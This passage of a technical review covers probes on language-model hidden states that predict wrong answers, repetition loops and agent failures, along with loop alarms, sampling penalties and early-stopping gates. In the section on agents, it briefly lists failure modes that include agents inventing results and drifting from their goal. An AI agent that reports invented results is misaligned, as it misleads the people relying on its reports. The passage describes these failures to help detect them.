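When results from several models are pooled, a score can also predict success by reflecting which model made the attempt. Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, studied the results of 497 agents on 17 benchmarks. When they assigned every task the same difficulty and used only the agents' estimated abilities, the AUROC for predicting success was still 0.715. A within-task comparison therefore has to hold the model fixed too.

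### A pre-registered test

Bulut next tested whether the start of an attempt adds anything to a question-only baseline, and fixed the analysis before looking at the test results. Two small models, Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B, attempted each of 89 mathematics problems once, with up to 16,384 tokens per attempt. The baseline used the benchmark's difficulty level, the topic, five simple counts from the problem's text, and which model was answering.

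The early signals were fifteen summaries of the first 512 tokens. They included the average and trend of token entropy, how much the next-token distribution changed between tokens, and the size and direction of the hidden state's steps. On 17 held-out problems, the baseline predicted success with an AUROC of 0.83. Adding the early signals raised it to 0.85, a gain of 0.026 (95% interval −0.054 to 0.167).

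In a second test, the aim was to predict whether a model could solve a problem from scratch within 4,096 tokens. The early signals lowered the AUROC from 0.88 to 0.78, though the interval for the change again included zero. Windows from 128 to 2,048 tokens, tried afterwards, produced no detectable gain either.

This is weak evidence that early signals carry no information. The main test had only 33 attempts, and its interval includes gains large enough to matter. For Gemma, the baseline already ranked all 16 test attempts perfectly, so no improvement was possible. For Ministral, the AUROC rose from 0.69 to 0.76, but 17 attempts are too few to interpret that change. The test also covered only fifteen chosen summaries, and a probe might find other information in the hidden states.

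### Rebuilding an early probe

A sharper test requires many attempts at each problem. Bulut used a public collection of 256 solutions to each of 128 mathematics problems, all generated by a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Bulut ran the recorded text through the model to recover its hidden states, then trained a probe like David's on them.

| Score after four tokens | AUROC | 95% interval |
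|---|---|---|
| Probe, attempts at all problems pooled | 0.849 | 0.735–0.919 |
| Probe, within each problem | 0.496 | 0.466–0.527 |
| Share of the problem's other attempts that were correct, pooled | 0.981 | 0.955–0.991 |

The pooled figure almost matches the published 0.84, but the same probe could not separate correct from incorrect attempts at the same problem. The within-problem test used all 5,632 attempts at the 22 problems that had enough correct and incorrect attempts. The probe's performance was indistinguishable from chance at each of ten positions up to token 512.

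The pooled AUROC also fell quickly, to 0.59 at token 16 and about 0.55 from token 32. Bulut thinks this is because the first hidden states carry information about the prompt, which fades as the model writes. In David's data, however, the AUROC stayed near 0.8 for about 100 tokens. The reconstruction reproduces the starting value but not the rest of the curve, and it used a different model and far fewer problems, so it can't show what a within-problem test would have found in the original experiment.

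A probe trained on pooled attempts might also miss information that a better-suited probe could use. To check this, Bulut subtracted each problem's average hidden state before training. The resulting probe was still at chance after four tokens but reached a within-problem AUROC of 0.556 after 32, with an interval from 0.522 to 0.588. Separate probes for each problem detected a strong early signal in three of the 22 problems, with AUROCs from 0.78 to 0.92. Those three problems contained only 84 of the 2,178 failures. In two of them, the failed solutions were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, apparently because the model sometimes answered without reasoning.

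Some information about the attempt is available early, but there is little of it on average, and it appears mainly where failures are rare. Bulut ran these checks after seeing the main results, and cautions that the experiments cover small models and the probe reconstruction covers only mathematics. Recovering the hidden states from a compressed copy of the model may have lost some detail, and a baseline using the hidden state at the end of the prompt would have been a stronger control than one using the problem's text.

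Within-task tests also leave out questions that a model always or never solves, because they use only questions with both outcomes. When Zhou and colleagues restricted their comparison between questions to this same set, certainty's score for ranking questions by accuracy fell from 0.740 to 0.666. The difference between that score and the within-question AUROC of 0.615 was no longer statistically clear. Part of the usual gap between pooled and within-task results may therefore come from removing the easiest and hardest questions.

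### Information about the attempt arrives late

He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) ran within-question tests on four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters in *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories*. Each model wrote 32 solutions per question. The researchers trained linear probes on the hidden states about 15% of the way through each solution. The table gives the average AUROC across models.

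| Benchmark | Across questions | Within questions |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Logical deduction (from BIG-Bench Hard) | 0.72 | 0.52 |

Eleven of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark lost at least 0.13. The exception was an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on school mathematics, which fell only from 0.63 to 0.62.

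In a separate experiment on school mathematics, He and colleagues cut solutions off at different points and asked the model to answer immediately. Almost none of the early answers were correct, but a probe could already predict, across questions, whether the full solution would be correct. The probe's AUROC first fell, then rose towards the end of the solution. They suggest that the early signal comes from the question and fades, while the late signal comes from progress towards an answer.

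Their own method, PAIR, trains only on pairs of solutions to the same question. It first assigns the steps of each solution to a fixed number of phases. With five phases, the steps of a three-step solution go to phases 1, 3 and 5. For each phase, it then fits a linear score $s$ by minimising

$$-\ln\sigma\big(s(h^+)-s(h^-)\big),$$

where $h^+$ comes from a correct solution and $h^-$ from a wrong one. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, anything the question adds equally to both states cancels out.

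The within-question AUROC generally rose in later phases, and in the final phase it ranged from 0.61 to 0.94 across the twelve combinations, averaging 0.80. An ordinary probe that read the tokens just before the answer averaged 0.72, so PAIR's training method probably helps. But like the end-of-solution classifier of Sun and colleagues, the final-phase score is closer to a check of the result than to a forecast. The phases also depend on the total number of steps, which is unknown during generation.

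Intervening on early hidden states had more effect than intervening on late ones, although the late states were easier to read. When He and colleagues pushed Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states in PAIR's direction during the first phase only, accuracy on school mathematics rose from 79.3% to 83.3%. The same intervention in the last phase had no effect.

Output-based scores follow a similar pattern. Zhou and colleagues found that certainty over the first 1,000 tokens ranked questions by difficulty nearly as well as certainty over the whole response. Short windows at the start were close to chance at telling attempts apart, and windows near the end worked better.

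Even then, a hidden-state probe may add little. In *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026) tested finished programs by DiffuCoder, a model that revises a whole text over several passes. A probe separated passing from failing programs for the same problem with an AUROC of 0.842, compared with 0.838 for token entropy, though on only 19 problems. For Qwen2.5-Coder, which writes from left to right, the model's own confidence scored 0.703 and the probe 0.677. Asking a model to judge its own reasoning is less reliable. In *ReasonOps* (2026), models that reread their finished solutions approved right and wrong ones at similar rates, giving a within-problem AUROC of 0.512.

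The best evidence for an early signal about the attempt comes from *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026). Kirin tested a probe on a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its layers four times per token. The probe read the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning on logic puzzles, using only attempts that had not yet stated an answer. In 73 pairs of a right and a wrong attempt at the same question, the probe scored the right one higher 74% of the time (interval 64% to 83%).

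A simple classifier based on the words in the same 48 tokens did as well, at 75%, so the signal was also in the visible text. The signal mostly picked out attempts in which the model would soon commit to a wrong answer. On school mathematics, the probe identified the right attempt in 53% of pairs, and in 57% with another version of the model. Both intervals included chance.

Some probes fall between these extremes. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) probes a long solution wherever the model states an intermediate answer, and found the strongest signal just before such an answer. Bulut does not dispute these results but predicts that they would be much weaker under a question-only baseline and a within-problem test.

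### Uses for a difficulty signal

A detector that only recognises hard questions can still be useful. If a model answers a certain kind of question correctly 10% of the time, declining to answer avoids nine wrong answers for every right one lost. A system could also send such questions to a stronger model or use more computation on them. It can make these decisions from the question's difficulty alone, but to choose the best of several attempts it needs to know how each one is going.

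Zhou and colleagues used the signal to decide when to stop sampling. They stopped once 32 responses to a question had shown high certainty in their first 1,000 tokens, or after 256 responses in total. Easy questions reached the target sooner. This method generated 82% fewer tokens than always taking 256 samples and a majority vote, while accuracy fell only from 78.7% to 78.4%. Giving more weight to responses with high certainty in their last 500 tokens then raised accuracy to 79.5%. The reduction in tokens looks large partly because the baseline takes so many samples. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that for agents too, task difficulty was a better guide to allocating computation than early warnings about single runs.

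But extra attempts are wasted if the model can't solve the problem at all. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, separated such failures from recoverable ones by restarting wrong solutions at many points and counting how often the model succeeded. More than half of the failures were on problems that the model almost never solved even from the start. Given a finished wrong solution, a classifier could partly distinguish these failures from solutions that a single step had ruined, but its AUROC was only about 0.05 higher than that of the best baseline without hidden states.

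Difficulty is also hard to estimate from a task description alone. Krsteski and Meyer combined text features with the entropy of several models, and their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.40 with measured difficulty. On benchmarks missing from the training data, the correlation fell to 0.23. Hidden states could be worth reading just to get a better estimate, but a study that makes this case should call its score a difficulty estimate and compare it with other difficulty estimates.

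### Controls for a convincing study

To show that a score describes the attempt, a study would need to report the following:

- **Within-task AUROC.** The same model should attempt each question several times, and the result should come with an interval and the number of questions that had both outcomes. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also recommend reporting $\lambda$ and the gap between the pooled and within-task figures.
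- **A question-only baseline.** It should include the hidden state at the end of the prompt as well as features of the text. In Kirin's larger set of puzzles, the probe's gain over token confidence shrank from 0.153 to 0.053 once the baseline included facts about the question.
- **Baselines from the same part of the attempt.** Token entropy, length and a classifier that reads the visible text would show whether hidden states are needed. Subhnil and colleagues found that a correctness probe with an AUROC of 0.81 was only 0.03 to 0.04 ahead of a classifier using eleven features of the text.
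- **Positions counted in tokens or steps.** A score taken "15% of the way through" depends on the final length. Later positions should also use the same set of attempts as earlier ones, because short attempts drop out and leave mostly hard questions.
- **Separate questions for training and testing.** If attempts at one question appear in both sets, a probe can memorise how often the model solves it.
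- **The smallest gain the test could have detected.** Without this, a result near chance may only mean that there were too few questions.

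## Repetition loops

A repetition loop is easier to recognise than a wrong answer, because a program can check the text for repeated passages. To improve on that check, a hidden-state monitor would have to raise an alarm before the text starts repeating, or catch loops in which the wording keeps changing.

### Why a model keeps repeating

Transformers contain attention heads, called induction heads, that specialise in copying. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes them as matching a prefix and copying what followed it. If a text has mentioned "Professor Okafor" and now ends in "Professor", an induction head attends to the earlier "Okafor" and makes it more likely as the next token. This usually helps, but in a passage that has already appeared twice, every token has a match, and each repetition adds another. *Resource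 Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises a theory in which induction heads then dominate the output and cause the entropy of the next token to collapse.

Attention also favours recent text. In the two models that *Circular Reasoning* examined closely, most attention went to the first few tokens and the last 128. Once a loop fills those 128 tokens, the model mostly attends to its own repetitions.

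A looping model's confidence rises with each cycle. Pipis and colleagues reproduced this in small transformers that they trained to walk through graphs. They made one training example in a thousand an endless loop. These loops were too rare to noticeably change how the walks began, but once a model had started looping, its probability of continuing climbed towards 1. Ordinary training data also contains some highly repetitive text, which could have the same effect.

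The sampling method can then remove the remaining chance of escape, as Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, explain. If the sampler picks the tokens of a repeated passage with probabilities $q_1, \dots, q_L$, the chance of completing one more cycle is

$$Q = q_1 q_2 \cdots q_L,$$

and the chance of completing several more is the product of their $Q$ values. For a ten-token sentence with every $q$ at 0.95, $Q$ is 0.60, and the chance of ten more cycles is only 0.006.

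Many systems, however, use top-p sampling, which keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold such as 0.9, and discards the rest. A token with a probability of 0.95 reaches that threshold by itself, so it is the only one kept. $Q$ then becomes 1, and the loop can't end while the probabilities stay that high. Chen and Wang repeated passages up to 200 times in the context of eleven models. With top-p at 0.9, between 71% and 100% of the passages had no way out of the loop during the last ten repetitions, while all of them had one without the cut-off.

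### Training data or the trained network?

One explanation for repetition is that models learn it from repetitive training data. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, describes the strongest evidence for this explanation, an experiment in which Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 on data sorted by repetitiveness and found that more repetitive data produced more repetitive output. The rival explanation is that repetition comes from properties of the trained network, such as its copying circuits.

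The two accounts overlap. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that whether induction heads form depends largely on how often and how reliably pairs of adjacent tokens recur in the training data. Repetitive data may therefore cause loops by leading the model to form the induction heads that sustain them.

Vera Zúñiga tested whether training data alone determines a model's tendency to repeat. The test gives a model two random tokens, adds its top prediction, drops the oldest token and repeats the process. In some runs, the model reaches a token that it then repeats forever, which is a fixed point as defined earlier. Zúñiga ran the test on 17 models, with 96 starting pairs each. The table shows four models of similar size, all trained on the same text collection, The Pile.

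| Model | Runs ending at a fixed point | Runs ending at the model's most common final token | That token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 43% | 43% | newline |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 5% | 46% | "side" |
| RWKV-4-169M | 0% | 47% | newline |
| Mamba-130M | 0% | 57% | "The" |

Pythia and RWKV reach the newline about equally often, but only Pythia stays there, so models of similar size trained on the same data can behave differently. Architecture may not be the reason, since Pythia and GPT-Neo are both transformers. The models also differ in their tokenisers, training schedules and other details.

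The census provides little evidence about loops in ordinary use. Vera Zúñiga reports that fixed points disappeared in four of six models when the window grew from two tokens to sixteen, and that a nine-token prompt could change a model's classification. The census also compares finished models, so it can't overturn an experiment that changed the training data and observed the effect.

### More than one mechanism

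The same model can produce identical loops through different internal processes. In *Repetitions are not all alike*, Mahaut and Franzon (2025) gave Pythia-1.4B the first 50 characters of each of 16,000 sentences and always chose the most likely next token. The model repeated itself in 82% of cases. They then made a second set of prompts, each containing one of the repeated passages twice, without the text that had led to it. Each new prompt produced the same loop as the original.

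Two attention heads supported repetition in both conditions. After natural text, they reached full strength only at the second cycle, when there was a repeated passage to copy. Other heads contributed in only one condition. After natural text, many heads each promoted repetition slightly, whereas with the copied passages, a few heads promoted it strongly and others counteracted it.

The model was also confident from the first cycle after natural text, but not after the copied passages. The set-up partly explains this, because the natural prompt contains the context that made the passage the model's top choice. The difference in heads is harder to explain this way, although that difference was much weaker in the smallest model, Pythia-70M.

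With top-p sampling and a prompt that already contained several cycles, loops after natural text usually continued with altered wording, while the copied passages continued almost word for word. A detector trained on artificially induced loops might therefore miss the start of natural ones, even if it detects both once they are well established.

### Why reasoning models loop

Pipis and colleagues tested models on problems from two years of a mathematics competition, sampling 20 solutions to each problem at several temperatures. Temperature controls how random the sampling is, and at zero the model always picks the most likely token. All the reasoning models looped at low temperatures, and smaller models looped more. At temperature zero, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 looped in 76% of its responses, compared with 37% for the 32-billion-parameter version.

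Distillation trains a small "student" model on text written by a larger "teacher". OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, while its teacher, QwQ-32B, looped in 4%. A student that had learned its teacher's behaviour perfectly would loop no more than the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues attribute much of the looping to errors in learning. The student also looped more on harder problems, in 51% of responses to the hardest third and 13% of responses to the easiest third. As with wrong answers, a score that only tracks difficulty could therefore appear to predict loops.

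The graph experiments show how such errors could cause loops. In one task, five branches lead away from a junction, and only one reaches the goal. At each point, the training walks move towards the goal with probability 0.7 and return to the start with probability 0.3. If a model can't distinguish the correct branch from the others, it spreads the 0.7 over all five, giving each 0.14. Returning to the start is then the most likely single action, so a model at temperature zero keeps returning. The trained transformer reached the goal in only 5.5% of walks at temperature zero, compared with 20% for choosing a branch at random.

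Raising the temperature breaks these loops but doesn't correct the model's wrong probabilities, which is why Pipis and colleagues call temperature a stopgap. In a version of the task whose training walks sometimes explored other branches, the model's output at temperature 1 averaged 67.4 tokens, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner.

In a second task, all five branches were equally likely in training, so the model had nothing difficult to learn. It still developed slight biases toward some branches, and these persisted each time it returned to the junction. At temperature zero, it revisited the same branches and reached the goal in 44% of walks. At higher temperatures, it succeeded in about 99%, with outputs no longer than the teacher's. Raising the temperature can therefore work well when the learning errors are small. The errors may be larger in real reasoning models, since the distilled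 students still wrote much more than their teacher at high temperature.

### Loop rates on LoopBench

*Circular Reasoning* introduces LoopBench, a set of 700 problems designed to provoke loops, with 100 problems of each of seven kinds. Three kinds require long calculations (square roots, long division and Newton's method), and four require many steps of logic (the Tower of Hanoi, truth-teller puzzles, path planning and logical paradoxes).

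The researchers distinguish numerical loops, which repeat digits, from statement loops, which repeat whole sentences. The table gives the percentage of open models' responses that looped, with separate rates for each type at temperature 0.6.

| Model | Numerical | Statement | Either, temperature 0.1 | Either, temperature 0.6 | Either, temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 17 | 45 | 92 | 62 | 19 |
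| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 14 | 36 | 67 | 50 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 9 | 6 | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 19 | 10 | 36 | 29 | 11 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 14 | 9 | 62 | 22 | 25 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 28 | 13 | 53 | 41 | 48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 19 | 1 | 53 | 20 | 17 |

Commercial models of the same period looped less at their default settings. With reasoning on, their rates ranged from 5% for Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 23% for MiMo-V2-Flash, and most of these loops were numerical. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

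Statement loops occur mostly in reasoning models. At temperature 0.6, no base or instruction-tuned model produced them in more than 3% of responses. Raising the temperature reduces statement loops but doesn't reliably reduce numerical loops. In Phi-4-reasoning, the rate of numerical loops rose from 20% at temperature 0.1 to 39% at temperature 1.0.

*Circular Reasoning* reports no significant link between looping and model size, which seems to contradict Pipis and colleagues. Its figures are more compatible with theirs when statement loops and numerical loops are counted separately, because the totals hide opposite trends. At temperature 0.6, statement loops fell from 10% to 5% to 4% across the Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, while numerical loops rose from 19% to 22% to 26%. One distilled model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, looped less than Qwen3-8B, so distillation doesn't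 always make looping worse.

Some numerical "loops" may be correct answers. The rule counts any repeated sequence of digits longer than 500 tokens as a loop, on the grounds that no problem requires more than 500 digits. However, one published example requires the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The root is exactly 9,999, so the correct answer has 700 zeros after the decimal point. A model that writes one token per digit would trigger the rule by answering correctly.

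### Hidden states inside a loop

*Circular Reasoning* compared the hidden states of the same token, such as the "But" that opens a paragraph, in successive cycles of a loop. Within a few cycles, the cosine similarity approached 1 and the distance between the states fell to almost zero. The researchers call this "state collapse". The states in different parts of a cycle can still be far apart, so the pattern is closer to the looping path defined earlier than to all states contracting towards one point.

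Convergence of this kind is almost inevitable, because the token and nearly all the recent text that the model attends to are the same from one repetition to the next. Linear classifiers separated looping states from normal ones with an AUROC of 0.989 or higher in all twelve models tested. This is also unsurprising, since the text is already repeating by then and a simple string comparison would find most of the same loops.

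Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, use a simple text detector that flags an output if it ends in a sequence of 5 to 40 tokens repeated at least three times, or if it contains four consecutive lines with the same content. In a blind human check of 81 outputs, 88% of the flagged outputs were real loops, and the detector found 82% of the real loops.

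More usefully, *Circular Reasoning* examines the sentences before a loop. The researchers averaged the last-layer hidden states of each sentence and sorted the averages into 200 clusters. In the runs they plotted, the reasoning began cycling through the same few clusters before any sentence repeated word for word. The sentences in this early phase were mostly expressions of doubt, such as "Wait, let me think differently." The researchers describe this cycling as a "semantic attractor".

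This analysis fits clusters to each complete run, including the loop itself, so it can't be used while the model is writing. It also relies on a handful of examples. A comparison of 50 looping and 50 normal runs gives broader evidence that something changes before the loop. Words such as "But" and "Wait", where the model is typically uncertain what comes next, became unusually frequent shortly before repetition began and received more attention. Entropy collapsed only once the loop had started, so an alarm that waits for low entropy would come too late to warn of it.

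### An alarm based on a running sum

To turn this change into a warning, *Circular Reasoning* applies a linear classifier to each sentence's average hidden state. The classifier learned to separate looping states from normal ones, and a positive score $x_i$ means that sentence $i$ resembles part of a loop. Single sentences often produce misleading scores, so the method adds up evidence with a cumulative sum, or CUSUM:

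$$S_i=\max(0,\;S_{i-1}+x_i-r), \qquad S_0=0.$$

The reference value $r$ is the average score in runs without loops. Scores above $r$ raise the sum and scores below it lower the sum, but the sum never falls below zero. The alarm sounds once the sum has stayed above a threshold for a set number of sentences in a row.

In this invented example, $r=-1$, the threshold is 4 and the sum has to stay above it for three sentences.

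| Sentence | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score $x_i$ | −2 | 2 | −3 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| $x_i-r$ | −1 | 3 | −2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Sum $S_i$ | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 9 | 11 |

An alarm that reacted to any positive score would sound at sentence 2. The cumulative sum does not trigger on that brief spike and raises the alarm at sentence 9, after a sustained rise in the score. If the first verbatim repetition came at sentence 50, the lead time would be 41 sentences.

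The researchers tested the method on statement loops in eight reasoning models, each set to always output the most likely next token. It caught between 64% and 76% of loops before the text repeated, and wrongly flagged between 24% and 34% of runs that didn't loop. For the loops it caught, the average lead time was 36 to 51 sentences, or about 1,300 to 1,900 tokens, depending on the model. Flagging a run after a single sentence above the threshold raised the average share of loops caught from 73% to 81%, but also raised false alarms from 29% to 51%.

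They didn't test early warning of numerical loops, because repeated digits can be a legitimate part of a calculation. The alarm therefore doesn't cover the most common kind of loop in the commercial models.

### How useful is the early warning?

A lead of 40 sentences would save much computation, but false alarms are a serious problem. On 200 graduate-level questions, Qwen3-8B fell into statement loops in 1.5% of its responses. At that rate, 1,000 responses would contain 15 loops. If the alarm performed as it did on LoopBench, it would catch about 10 of them and interrupt about 296 healthy runs.

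Some of the early detections may also be coincidences. An alarm that goes off in 29% of healthy runs will sometimes go off for unrelated reasons in a run that loops much later. The test counts such an alarm as a success, and a very early one raises the average lead time. The 73% detection rate is well above 29%, so the score is informative, but not every detection reflects an approaching loop.

The false-alarm rate is also strangely high given how the researchers set the threshold. They describe it as 1.2 to 1.5 times the highest sum in 50 loop-free calibration runs per model. If the test runs resembled those 50, no more than about one in 51 should exceed even the highest calibration sum. The calibration runs may have been unrepresentative, or the threshold may differ from its description.

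The choice of $r$ could contribute to the false alarms. Because $r$ equals the average normal score, the sum doesn't tend to fall during a healthy run. It behaves like a random walk that can't go below zero, so its peak is likely to be higher in longer runs. Setting $r$ between the normal and looping averages would pull the sum back towards zero in healthy runs. This might reduce false alarms, but it would also delay the alarm and might shorten the lead time.

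It is also unclear whether the alarm needs hidden states. Expressions of doubt become more frequent in the visible text before a loop, and a program could count words such as "Wait" and "But" in a sliding window. *Circular Reasoning* compares its method only with a version that lacks the persistence rule. A convincing test would compare the method with this word count and with a detector of loosely paraphrased sentences, all at the same false-alarm rate.

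### What can follow an alarm

The simplest response is to stop the run, which saves tokens but leaves the task unfinished. *Circular Reasoning* inserts an instruction to conclude and give the answer, either after a sentence has repeated three times or at the earlier alarm. The early version raised the share of runs that finished their reasoning within 4,000 further tokens by 2 to 8 percentage points, for example from 80% to 88% in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. With 50 runs per model, that is one to four extra runs, and their answers may still be wrong.

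Another option is to go back to a point before the loop and sample again, or to hand the text to a stronger model. Pipis and colleagues gave the teacher model the text before the final loop in one looping solution by OpenThinker3-1.5B, and the teacher continued without getting stuck and made substantial progress, even at temperature zero. Chen and Wang's analysis suggests a variation that takes less compute: temporarily lifting the top-p cut-off so that alternative tokens can be sampled again.

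A transformer stores the attention vectors of earlier tokens in a cache to avoid recomputing them. When *LoopGuard* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) detects a loop, it deletes the repeated passages from this cache, so the model can no longer attend to the copies that were sustaining the loop. It keeps the first 32 tokens, a thin sample of the older text and part of the recent text that isn't repetitive.

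Its alarm uses tokens and their probabilities rather than hidden states. It checks whether the last 256 tokens contain few distinct tokens, whether they compress unusually well, and whether the model has given its top token a probability above 0.9 for several steps. The alarm requires at least two of these signs, along with evidence that the repetition is persisting.

Xu and colleagues tested LoopGuard on a benchmark of prompts written to cause loops, which is also named LoopBench but contains different tasks. In two models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, LoopGuard reduced the loop rate from 93.5–100% to 1.3–2.7%. Part of this reduction could come from the definition of a loop, which includes only runs that nearly reach the 2,500-token limit, because outputs with LoopGuard averaged about 1,400 tokens. But the share of distinct tokens also rose from around 0.1 to around 0.5. Halving a text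 can at most double that share, so the outputs did become more varied.

The timing of the intervention made a large difference. Pruning the cache continuously left 79.8% of runs looping, and relying only on the model's confidence left 35.4%. The full method intervened 4.8 times per run on average, which suggests the models often started looping again. On separate questions about long documents, LoopGuard scored 53.6, compared with 50.5 for the complete cache, so the pruning didn't seem to harm ordinary use. The loop tests measured variety and length, not whether the models completed their tasks correctly.

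### Preventing loops without an alarm

A monitor also has to compete with sampling methods that constantly discourage repetition. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) presents DRY, which lowers the score of any token that would continue a repeat of earlier text. The penalty grows exponentially with the length of the match. With the usual settings, it is 1.4 for a three-token match and about 70 for a ten-token match.

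To protect formatting, DRY restarts the match at newlines, colons, quotation marks and asterisks. Chen and Wang show that DRY can therefore fail to stop some loops. If a repeated record never has more than six tokens between such characters, the penalty can't exceed 4.29. A token with a probability of 0.999 before the penalty would still have about 0.93 after it, so a top-p threshold of 0.9 would exclude every alternative.

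Adding a second penalty to DRY's, one that grows with the number of times a continuation has already occurred, reduced loops from 167 to 34 in 1,800 responses with structured formats, and loops that ran to the length limit from 150 to none. DRY's original penalty lowered accuracy on mathematics by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points. The new penalty by itself avoided that loss, and only one of the 1,800 responses ran to the limit.

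Penalties on individual tokens can do more damage, because correct text also repeats tokens. When Lazaridis and colleagues set a standard repetition penalty to 1.3 in one Gemma 4 model, 22 of 30 attempts at a programming task ran to the length limit with increasingly broken syntax. At the same setting, "I cannot help with that" became "I cannot help with thus".

They instead edited a small number of the models' weights. On new prompts and random seeds, the edit reduced looping responses across four Gemma 4 models from 46 to 12 out of 384. But when they allowed longer responses, the remaining failures in the two larger models shifted towards what they call doom looping, where the model spends thousands of tokens revisiting and rephrasing a fact it can't recall, without settling on an answer.

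A hidden-state monitor could be most useful for detecting doom loops, since exact text matching may never find them. The recurring clusters reported in *Circular Reasoning* suggest that hidden states might reveal these loops, but the paper tested its alarm only on loops that eventually repeated word for word.

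## Agents that go off course

An agent works in rounds in which the model writes reasoning and an action, such as a search or a command, and a tool returns a result that the model reads next. A trajectory of a run usually has one point per round, often the hidden state at the last token of the action. The steps between these points are hard to interpret because much of the text between them came from tools. A large step could mean that the agent has changed its plan, or only that a test suite printed 3,000 lines of output. Mistakes in actions can also be harder to undo than mistakes in reasoning, since the agent may not be able to restore an order it has cancelled.

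### What counts as derailment

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) describes agents that repeat the same action, hit repeated tool errors, drift from their goal, invent results, carry on with corrupted data or stop without finishing. Many of these failures are visible in the log as soon as they begin.

An agent may misread a date at step 3 and then book every flight for the wrong week without making another mistake. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore looks for the earliest step whose error causes the final failure, which is step 3 in this example. Finding that step usually requires knowing how the run ended.

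There may also be little time to react. Dubey examined 771 failed runs from a public collection that marks where each failure began. Of these runs, 61% ended within three steps of that point, and only 7% continued for nine steps or more. An alarm raised then would have saved little computation in most of the runs, though it could still have stopped a harmful last action.

### A gate after every round

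In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) make the strongest case for stopping agents early. They tested three models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters in two simple environments, TextCraft, a text game where the agent makes an item by following recipes, and WebShop, where it buys a product that matches a request. They ran each model 800 times in each environment, with eight attempts at each of 100 tasks in TextCraft and four at each of 200 tasks in WebShop.

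After each of the first six rounds, a linear probe reads the hidden state at the last token of the agent's action and estimates the risk that the run will fail. If the estimate exceeds that round's threshold, a gate stops the run. The main danger is stopping a run that would have succeeded, so the user sets a target for recall, which here means the share of successful runs that pass every gate.

To set a threshold, Ruan and colleagues take successful runs from a calibration set and count how many would pass the gate. If $k$ of $n$ pass, the true pass rate could be lower than $k/n$, so they use an exact lower bound $p$ with 95% confidence, which solves

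$$\sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}p^{j}(1-p)^{n-j}=0.05.$$

With 100 successful runs, the bound is 0.970 if all of them pass, 0.953 if 99 pass and 0.938 if 98 pass. A gate that has to let through 95% of successes needs a bound of at least 0.95, so it can stop at most one of the 100. The method picks the lowest threshold that meets this requirement.

The share of successful runs that pass all six gates depends on whether the gates stop the same runs. If two gates each pass 98% of successes, together they pass 98% if they stop the same successful runs and 96% if they stop different ones. Ruan and colleagues therefore try six required pass rates at each gate, from 0.85 to 1, and simulate all 46,656 combinations on a second set of tasks. Among the combinations whose recall on those tasks is at least two percentage points above the target, they choose the one that saves the most tokens. They then measure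 its performance on the remaining 60% of tasks and repeat the whole procedure with 20 random splits.

The table shows the average percentage of generated tokens saved. The single gate is the best policy that can stop runs at only one round.

| Environment and model | Single gate, 90% recall | Six gates, 90% recall | Six gates, 95% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft, Qwen-2.5-7B | 40.1 | 60.2 | 45.0 |
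| TextCraft, Llama-3.2-3B | 22.0 | 34.7 | 17.2 |
| TextCraft, Qwen3-1.7B | 29.9 | 47.3 | 26.8 |
| WebShop, Qwen-2.5-7B | 19.2 | 35.9 | 20.6 |
| WebShop, Llama-3.2-3B | 2.8 | 24.7 | 13.6 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B | 8.3 | 54.9 | 41.5 |

Using several gates helped most where the signal appeared late. For Qwen3-1.7B in WebShop, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.591 after the first round to 0.896 after the third. In TextCraft, the probe for Qwen-2.5-7B already reached 0.86 after the first round.

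The savings varied between splits, with standard deviations of 6 to 16 percentage points for the six-gate results in the table. Average recall stayed within 2.4 points of its target, but recall on individual splits sometimes fell below it. In a closer check of Qwen-2.5-7B in TextCraft, between one and four of the 20 splits fell short, depending on the target. Even when the method works as intended, a 90% target means losing one in ten runs that would have succeeded.

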